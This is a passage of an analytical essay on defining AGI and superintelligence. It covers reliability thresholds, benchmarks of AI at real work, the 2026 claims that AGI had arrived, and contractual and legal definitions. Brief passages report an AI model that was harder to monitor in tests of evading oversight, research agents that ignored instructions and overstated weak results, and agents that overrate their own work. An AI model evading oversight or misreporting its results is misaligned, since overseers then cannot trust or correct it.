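People who bet on AGI need written conditions for the same reason. In 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of Marcus's five tasks in 2029. Marcus later clarified that a single system must do all three. Others raised the stake to $500,000 within a week, but Musk had not replied by then.

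At the end of 2024 Marcus made a similar bet, at odds of ten to one, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Four of the tasks come from the offer to Musk. In the table, "open" means the evidence doesn't settle the matter and a judge would have to decide.

| Task | Bet | Reliability in the wording | Beyond most people? | Position in November 2026 |
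|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain it | Both | Accurate, with nothing made up | No | Open |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Both | "Reliably" | No | Open |
| Cook competently in any kitchen | Musk | – | No | Open; needs a robot |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Both | "Reliably" | Yes | Open |
| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | Both | Any proof | Yes | Probably close |
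| Write short biographies and obituaries | Brundage | No obvious hallucinations | No | Open |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Brundage | – | No | Shown for simple games |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Brundage | No invented cases | Yes | Open |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Brundage | – | Nearly everyone | Probably unmet |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Brundage | – | Nearly everyone | Probably unmet |
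| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Brundage | – | Nearly everyone | Arguable |

The evidence on mathematics has changed most. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Converting any published proof into a form a computer can check is a different task, but a system that can do what Claude did probably has most of the skill. It is less clear whether the proof also counts as a Nobel-worthy discovery, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and the bet allows little or no human involvement. The same post describes AI as still remarkably bad at writing, so the bet's books and screenplays look further away.

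The two bets set very different standards. An ordinary person could pass the test Marcus offered Musk by doing the three easier tasks. The bet with Brundage requires at least one achievement on the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, because doing the other seven tasks would leave a system one short. One reader of the announcement said that these three tasks verged on superintelligence. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if most people agreed that AGI had arrived.

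Another reader complained that the bet doesn't mention repeatability, so one legal brief without invented cases might be enough, even from a system that often invents them. A third reader pointed out that 10,000 lines of code could be an operating system kernel or a much simpler website. The judges have broad discretion to deal with such problems, so part of the definition won't be settled until they decide.

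### Milestones that avoid the word AGI

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to do particular jobs rather than when AGI will arrive. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two later milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

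The definition of SAR deals with reliability without stating a success rate, because a company wouldn't prefer AI researchers that ruined expensive experiments through unnoticed mistakes unless they were productive enough to make up for it. An SAR need not be AGI, since it could be useless outside AI research. TED-AI is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI because it is compared with the top expert. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi advises asking "time until what?" whenever people discuss timelines, because they may mean anything from when AI gains a particular ability to when humans can no longer change the outcome.

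A more concrete milestone still requires a choice of threshold. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reduced his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, growing from one year to three takes log₂ 3, or 1.58, doublings, which is a little over six months. The lower requirement would therefore bring the forecast forward by about six months even if he hadn't changed his mind about how fast AI was improving. The effect would be smaller in a model where progress speeds up, because the last doublings would take less than four months each.

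By contrast, the project's forecasts in November 2026 changed because of new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. All the forecasters now expected SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

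They forecast the same milestone with several methods. Their main model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Extending the trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. These dates span about sixteen months, even though the definition is the same. Even the most optimistic version of the model had put the chance of such fast progress by November 2026 below 4%, so its new dates deserve some caution. thezvi thinks an SAR in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

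### How much a stricter success rate delays the date

Time horizons make it possible to estimate how much a reliability requirement delays a milestone. Suppose horizons double every D months, and the horizon at the stricter success rate is shorter by a factor of f. The stricter milestone then comes later by

delay = D × log₂ f

At a doubling time of four months, which is close to several recent estimates, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the milestone by 9.3 months (log₂ 5 = 2.32 doublings) if the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. That ratio is in the middle of the range METR measured. Requiring 99% success delays the milestone by 6.1 doublings, or about two years, if the failure rate is constant, because the 99% horizon is then 1/69 as long as the 50% horizon.

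For example, suppose the best system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and someone defines AGI as a system that can complete a month-long project of 160 working hours. The best system would meet this definition in 13 months at a 50% success rate, 23 months at 80%, and 38 months at 99%. Two people who agree completely about the technology could therefore give dates about two years apart if one requires a system to finish half its projects and the other requires it to finish nearly all of them.

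The two-year figure is probably too low, because the 80% horizons METR measured are shorter than they would be with a constant failure rate. The table compares three curves. The second is METR's S-shaped curve, adjusted so that the factor at 80% is five. The third is Ord's Weibull curve, in which the failure rate falls during a task.

| Required success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's type of curve | Weibull curve with k = 0.6 |
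|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 11 months | 15 months | 18 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 31 months | 41 months |

The curves differ by four months at 80% reliability, but by 17 months at 99%, where there are hardly any measurements. Defining AGI to require 99% reliability therefore makes its date later and much harder to estimate.

Requiring repeated success delays the date further. If the failure rate is constant, completing a task eight times in a row is as hard as completing one task eight times as long. Eight is three doublings, so if the length of task a system can complete doubles about every four months, it would need another year to complete the whole series as reliably as it could complete a single task.

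All these delays are proportional to the doubling time. If horizons double every seven months, as they did in METR's older data, requiring 80% reliability adds 16 months and requiring 99% adds three and a half years. If they double every two months, the delays shrink to about five months and one year. The choice between 80% and 99% therefore matters less to someone who expects AI to automate its own research next year than to someone who expects steady progress.

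### If reliability improves more slowly than task length

The calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, that this rate stays constant, and that the tasks in the definition resemble the ones METR uses. The first assumption fits METR's original study, but not the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, when the 80% horizon barely grew.

If the 50% horizon still doubles every four months but the 80% horizon doubles only every six, the 80% horizon takes 34 months instead of 23 to grow fiftyfold, from 3.2 hours (a fifth of 16) to 160 hours. The delay compared with 50% success then rises from nine months to 21. If the 80% horizon doubles every eight months, the delay is 32 months.

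The delay also now depends on task length. If the 80% horizon doubles every six months, the delay is 28 months for a year-long project of 2,000 hours and 21 months for the month-long one. When both horizons grow at the same rate, the delay is nine months for either project. Slow progress in reliability therefore delays AGI most under definitions that require long, independent work.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds some evidence of slower progress. On tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to AI, the horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend would predict. But four months is a short period, and the 50% horizon on the same tasks may have grown slowly too, so the result doesn't show that reliability was lagging behind task length. If it did grow slowly, the mistaken assumption would be that real work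 resembles METR's tasks, and even the date for 50% success would be too early.

Systems might also never reach a 99% success rate, however long their horizons become. If a system misunderstands one request in fifty, regardless of how long the task takes, it can't succeed more than 98% of the time. Extending the trend in task length would still produce a date for 99% success, but that date would be meaningless until someone fixed the misunderstandings.

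## AI systems at real work, and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Forecasts based on time horizons assume that METR's tasks resemble ordinary paid work. Under OpenAI's Charter, the test of AGI is whether autonomous systems outperform people at most such work. Researchers have begun to check this by giving AI systems jobs that professionals have already done and comparing the results. Brand and Burnham report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the best AI score in February 2026 was 4% on one such benchmark and 74% on another.

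### Freelance projects

The lower score comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, developed with the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) bought most of its 240 projects from experienced freelancers on the website Upwork. The work includes architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

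Three evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first tests the best agent, Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%. These were cheaper than average, priced by the professionals at $1,720 out of $143,991 for the whole set, so Manus did 1.2% of the work by value.

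About 46% of the agents' submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files, with some overlap. Agents submitted eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and pictures of a house that looked different from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to the agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking meant looking at a design or trying out a game. A freelancer would notice an eight-second video before sending it, so an agent that misses the problem does not meet the requirement to notice and repair errors.

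By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more resources. The newer models had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The first agents had one hour, according to Brand and Burnham, and $30, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newer models also had a critic, a second agent that sent work back for revision, because agents tend to overrate their own work.

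Some failures are hard to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and delivered it with a misshapen 3D model. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work. People had accepted only 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work that the judge accepted would have failed with human evaluators. The judge did rank the models in roughly the right order, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

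The delays calculated from METR's time horizons may hold for software work, but they don't carry over to freelance work in general. On the RLI, an agent's chance of success doesn't fall for projects that take people longer. Agents still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

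### Office work and the cost of checking it

The higher score comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mainly digital occupations, chosen for having the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

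For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the AI's work with an expert's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

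A win rate doesn't show how bad the losses are, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate GPT-5's work on tasks where a grader had preferred the human professional's. The experts rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. They rated another 26% as bad. For 23%, they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's work.

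GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so about 1.8% of all its work was catastrophic. If an office gave it one such task every working day and nobody checked the results, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten weeks would be about 60%, assuming the failures are independent. The study doesn't give the same ratings for the human experts' work, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was less dependable than they were.

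The study also estimated how much time GPT-5 would save if an expert checked everything it produced and redid whatever wasn't good enough. The expected time per task is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

- **M** is the time the model takes, about 4.5 minutes.
- **R** is the time an expert needs to review the result, 109 minutes.
- **w** is the share of the model's work that is good enough, 39% for GPT-5.
- **H** is the time an expert needs to do the task alone, 404 minutes.

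The table applies the formula to GPT-5 and then to hypothetical models that are equally fast but produce better work.

| Arrangement | Time per task | Speed compared with the expert alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 404 minutes | 1 |
| 39% of the model's work is good enough; expert checks everything | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 74% is good enough; expert checks everything | 219 minutes | 1.8 times |
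| All of it is good enough; expert still checks everything | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |
| All of it is good enough; nobody checks | 4.5 minutes | 90 times |

A model saves no time unless at least 28% of its work is good enough. Even flawless work makes the expert only 3.6 times faster if she still has to check it. To get most of the possible saving, she must stop checking, which is sensible only if mistakes are very rare, harmless or easy to spot. OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", which hardly describes a system that outperforms people only when an expert spends nearly two hours reviewing each result.

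### Why the two benchmarks give such different impressions

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the RLI, so a difference between models can't explain the gap, although the RLI runs used less reasoning effort. The two benchmarks differ mainly in the work they test. GDPval is mostly research and writing, usually delivered as text or office documents. The RLI includes only work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of animation, 3D modelling and music, where models are weaker. Brand and Burnham also suspect that poor software held the first agents back.

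RLI projects take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but length is probably not the main reason for the low scores, since agents do no worse on the longer RLI projects. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, supports this: its tasks in banking, consulting and law take experts only two hours, yet in February 2026 the best model passed 30% of them. The relevant documents are mixed with files about other clients and unfinished projects, as they might be in a real office. However, the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so the results aren't directly comparable.

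Both benchmarks leave out physical work, teamwork and conversations with clients. They also supply all the information a worker needs, which is rare in real jobs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would mean people delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could replace whole professions.

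Whether AI already does "most economically valuable work" as well as people therefore depends on which benchmark real work resembles. If each piece of work resembled either GDPval or the RLI, at least 66% of all work would have to resemble GDPval for AI to match professionals on more than half of it, based on scores from February 2026. The Charter's standard is "outperform", though, and counting only outright wins on GDPval raises the required share to at least 82%. Including physical work would raise it further.

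Economic statistics can't settle whether AGI has arrived either. As of May 2026, seven of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) showed no evidence that AI was transforming the economy. But a technology can exist for years before it changes the statistics, as electricity did, so these figures are better evidence about adoption than about ability. *Work at the Frontier* (OpenAI and Upwork, November 2026) found that AI-related freelance projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. This suggests that many clients still want to pay people for work that involves AI.

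### Agents doing research

Research is a harder test than most office work, because nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to further computing power. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

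The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and spent less than half of their budget on the model. They also ignored explicit instructions, including the limit on paper length.

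The agents had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Better calibration would not have helped much, because the agents received accurate warnings and still failed to fix their work.

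The experiment was small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The standard was also very high. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and most skilled professionals couldn't write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either. So the rejections are strong evidence that these agents couldn't replace leading researchers, but weak evidence that they fall short of a typical adult.

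In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached a more modest goal, an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

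Calling the system an "intern" lowers the standard it has to meet, because people expect to supervise interns. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. If that was also true in October, when OpenAI reported a 35% success rate, the agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks alone. OpenAI doesn't say how often a human intern would need help with the same tasks, and researchers may have intervened in some cases only because they changed their minds. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, so people were still deciding what was worth investigating.

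### Huang's billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, how far away AGI was. Fridman meant an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied that AGI was already here. He said the company wouldn't have to last, since an agent might create an app that became hugely popular for a while and then disappeared. He also said that 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia.

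This definition sets a very high bar for achievement but requires almost no reliability. Hardly anyone has founded a billion-dollar company, so most people would fail the test. But AI passes if a single agent succeeds, however many others fail. If each of 100,000 agents had a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%, although any particular agent would almost certainly fail. Huang's remark about Nvidia suggests that he didn't think these agents could do his own job, which includes keeping a company going for decades. He could make his claim and still think AI is very unreliable.

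### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked GPT-6 Astra to AGI when the company released the model in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He said of Astra's role, "I think it might be about this model." Zeeb (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained*, quotes him as saying that it is "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era."

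These remarks express a belief, a possibility or a feeling, and none includes a definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter has one, but users are poorly placed to apply it. An accountant may see Astra do most of her work and a cook may see it do almost none of his, but neither can tell from their own job whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Reliability came up at the launch, mainly as a matter of safety. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said that when models do more by themselves, "we have to be able to trust them more". OpenAI had therefore tried to teach Astra to stay within what a user intended. The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Axios said it was not yet clear whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

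In a later test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Astra passed 42.6% of 122 long professional tasks. Its average score was 73.1%, presumably because it often got a large part of a task right without completing it. A worker who left more than half of her assignments unfinished or wrong would need close supervision, even if each one was three-quarters done. But the test doesn't include a human score, and professionals might also fail many of the tasks.

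The launch also doesn't seem to mark a clear boundary between AGI and other AI. Three models from other companies passed more of Snorkel's tasks than Astra, though the best, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed only four more. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of general ability, Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and cost less than half as much per task. If Astra is AGI because of its general ability, several of its competitors probably are too. Chen and colleagues had already argued in *Nature* that earlier models had human-level intelligence.

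Marcus disputed that Astra is AGI. His definition requires an AGI to be at least about as reliable as people, so evidence that Astra rarely makes mistakes on unfamiliar work would count heavily in its favour. The same evidence wouldn't satisfy Goertzel, who thought Astra lacked a creative spark, or Bach, who objected to how much text such systems need to learn from.

### Musk and LeCun on superintelligence

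In November 2026 the same disagreement arose over superintelligence. After reports that AI had helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. LeCun disagreed, pointing to self-driving cars and household robots.

Reports about the proof conflict. According to thezvi, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced it. A successful computer check of the Lean version would be strong evidence that the steps are valid. People would still have to confirm independently that the formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on unproved assumptions. How much the result shows about AI also depends on how much Alpoge contributed.

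Even if the proof is sound, it shows superhuman ability in only one field. An unreliable system can also succeed more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because only one checked attempt has to be correct, whereas a driver has to get every junction right. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed people in "virtually all domains of interest". Driving and housework interest many people, so LeCun's examples are good evidence that current systems don't meet that definition.

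Failures at physical tasks are weaker evidence under Good's definition, which covers only intellectual activities. A defender of Musk could say that a machine might surpass every scientist and still lack a suitable body for loading a dishwasher. But Good required the machine to surpass people in all intellectual activities, and one proof can't establish that. The agents that failed to produce an acceptable research paper were working on intellectual tasks, so their failure is relevant to Good's definition, although they were older models.

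### GPT-6 Astra under six definitions

Astra's results are strongest in mathematics, where OpenAI reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. It also learned ARC Prize's games about as well as humans do. There is much less evidence about its performance at ordinary work, and the RLI results of July 2026 predate Astra. The table therefore separates the definitions Astra fails from those it hasn't been properly tested against.

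| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Missing evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level general intelligence, Chen and colleagues | Research-level mathematics, as well as conversation | Little that their argument requires | Met |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Strong in mathematics and at learning new games | An agreed list of tasks, and comparisons with adults who have each skill | Arguable |
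| AGI, OpenAI's Charter | Passed 42.6% of 122 professional tasks | An RLI score, human scores on the same tasks, and how often it needs help | Not shown |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | No published test of this kind | Results on thousands of ordinary tasks, followed by a search for failures lasting months | Unknown |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No full score; GPT-5 scored 57% | Results in all ten domains, especially long-term memory | Unknown |
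| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | A software model can't bathe a patient or lay bricks unaided | None needed | Not met |

Better reliability could be enough to meet Legg's definition, and it would help meet the Charter's by reducing the need for supervision. It wouldn't change the verdict under Grace's definition, because a perfectly reliable program still couldn't lay bricks, or under Chen and colleagues' definition, which Astra already meets.

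## Definitions in contracts and laws, and the case for dropping the term

Until April 2026, OpenAI could have changed its financial obligations to Microsoft by declaring that it had built AGI, if a panel of experts agreed. Contracts and laws attach consequences to a definition, so the people who write them must resolve problems that researchers can leave open.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

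When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. The companies' 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used almost the same definition as OpenAI's Charter, but with "a highly autonomous system" in place of "systems". Because of the singular, a hundred specialised programs that together outperformed people at most economically valuable work might be AGI under the Charter but not under the contract.

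A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. Willison quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

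Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, but they depend on competition. If three companies had equally capable systems and cut their prices until they barely covered their costs, none would make $100 billion, so none would have AGI by this test. Profits reflect reliability only to the extent that customers notice mistakes and pay less because of them. The reported wording concerned the ability to generate profits, so someone might still have had to forecast them.

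Originally, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely on the strength of one impressive model. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced that month (OpenAI, 2025) with those it announced in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

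| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
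| Selling access to OpenAI's models through other cloud providers | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they wanted outside experts to decide. But in the announcement, the companies didn't say who would choose the experts, what evidence they would use or how often a system could fail and still pass. Microsoft had also made sure it wouldn't lose everything, since its licence would now cover models built after AGI.

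The companies' leaders had already spoken dismissively of AGI, the idea their contract depended on. According to The Decoder, Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) in February, the companies still said the contractual definition and process were unchanged.

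Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that the expert panel was gone too, and that OpenAI no longer had a formal duty to announce that it had reached AGI.

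When Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" in September 2026, his words had no effect on the contract. Six months earlier, the expert panel would still have had to verify a declaration of AGI. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

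Musk's court case didn't settle the meaning of AGI either. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury "this isn't a technical case", because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

### What a contract needs from a definition

Researchers can disagree for decades about what counts as AGI, but the parties to a contract that depends on the answer need a yes or no by a particular day, from someone they both accept, based on evidence that neither can easily manipulate.

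Suppose a company has to pay its partner $5 billion a year until it builds AGI. If time horizons double every four months, requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays a milestone by two years or more, so a definition that doesn't mention reliability leaves at least $10 billion in dispute. Even if both sides agreed on every test result, they could end up in court, with the company arguing that 50% success is enough and the partner arguing that AGI requires 99%.

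Many contracts contain vague terms and work well enough. Lawyers can usually predict how a court will apply "reasonable care", for example, because judges have applied it in a great many earlier cases. A panel on AGI would have had no earlier cases to follow, and it would probably have given only one verdict.

A definition based on people's work is close to what OpenAI and Microsoft presumably cared about, but it is very hard to check. A profit target is easier to check but may have little to do with a system's abilities. The companies eventually chose a date, 2030, which anyone can check but is unrelated to AI. Their choice doesn't prove that AGI is impossible to define for a contract, since Exame points out that the new terms also suited OpenAI's plans to win more corporate customers and prepare to go public.

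### Superintelligence in public documents

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This description doesn't include reliability, although "essentially all" suggests that a system with a few weak spots would still count. To enforce the prohibition, a regulator would also need a way to recognise a superintelligence while a company was still developing it, before anyone could test it against people.

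The United States government now uses "superintelligence" for much less capable software. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in most official documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order's stated reason is that the best current systems go well beyond what people envisioned when they coined the older term, as Mondaq's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology And Launches SI-Powered America.gov* reports. But the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, "Super Intelligence" has the meaning that an existing statute gives to artificial intelligence.

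That statute covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A program that recommends films therefore counts as super intelligence in federal documents, even if its recommendations are poor. The president's science adviser has until late November 2026 to propose a new definition, which would need an act of Congress to become law. If it replaced the current definition and required systems to outperform people, many programs could fall outside laws that now apply to them.

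On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, checks by an internal team, outside audits and supervision by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that the promises are voluntary and the accord specifies no penalties. The commitments apply to companies that build frontier models, the most advanced ones, so nobody has to establish that a model is superintelligent before they take effect.

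The accord addresses reliability through its controls. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, these should ensure that systems operate safely and as intended, and that they don't gain access to other systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore treats reliability as something companies must work towards, whereas Marcus treats it as part of the definition of AGI.

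The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence. The system must be able to work autonomously and effectively for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to meet these conditions. Since matching people in most domains is enough, the bill's superintelligence is closer to what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI than to Bostrom's superintelligence. The word "effectively" implies some reliability, but the definition doesn't specify a success rate.

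The European Union's AI Act uses neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". It applies certain duties to "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so needs stricter supervision, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can count calculations before it knows what the model can do. It can't tell much from the count about whether the model is reliable, but the duties don't depend on reliability.

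### Why safety rules and claims of achievement need different thresholds

An attacker who uses AI to break into computer networks needs only one success. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts and tries 100 networks with independent results, it has an over 99% chance of getting into at least one. The relevant measure of this danger is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a company sells the same agent to replace its customers' security staff, the agent should meet a standard closer to pass^k, the chance of succeeding in all k attempts.

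An unreliable system can also do harm by accident. A rule that applied only to systems as dependable as people would exempt those most likely to wipe a customer's records by mistake. So even legislators who think AGI requires reliability have good reason to leave it out of the definition that determines which systems need inspection.

How much evidence people should demand also depends on the harm a mistake would do. Suppose overlooking a dangerous system does 50 times as much harm as inspecting a harmless one. Inspection is then worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. But if falsely announcing AGI would do four times as much harm as delaying a true announcement, a company should wait until it is at least 80% sure. The same evidence could therefore justify accepting an inspection while holding off on the announcement.

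But safety rules shouldn't always have a low bar. If inspectors had to examine the film recommender the same way as an agent that can attack networks, they would waste most of their time. A rule for deciding when a system may run a power station without supervision should demand much more reliability than a rule for deciding when to inspect it, so one legal definition of AGI would be a poor basis for both decisions.

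### The case against AGI as a goal or milestone

If different purposes need different thresholds, it may be better to drop the term "AGI". In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose worthwhile goals, and argue that talk of AGI worsens all six. One trap is the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word wrongly assume that they want the same thing.

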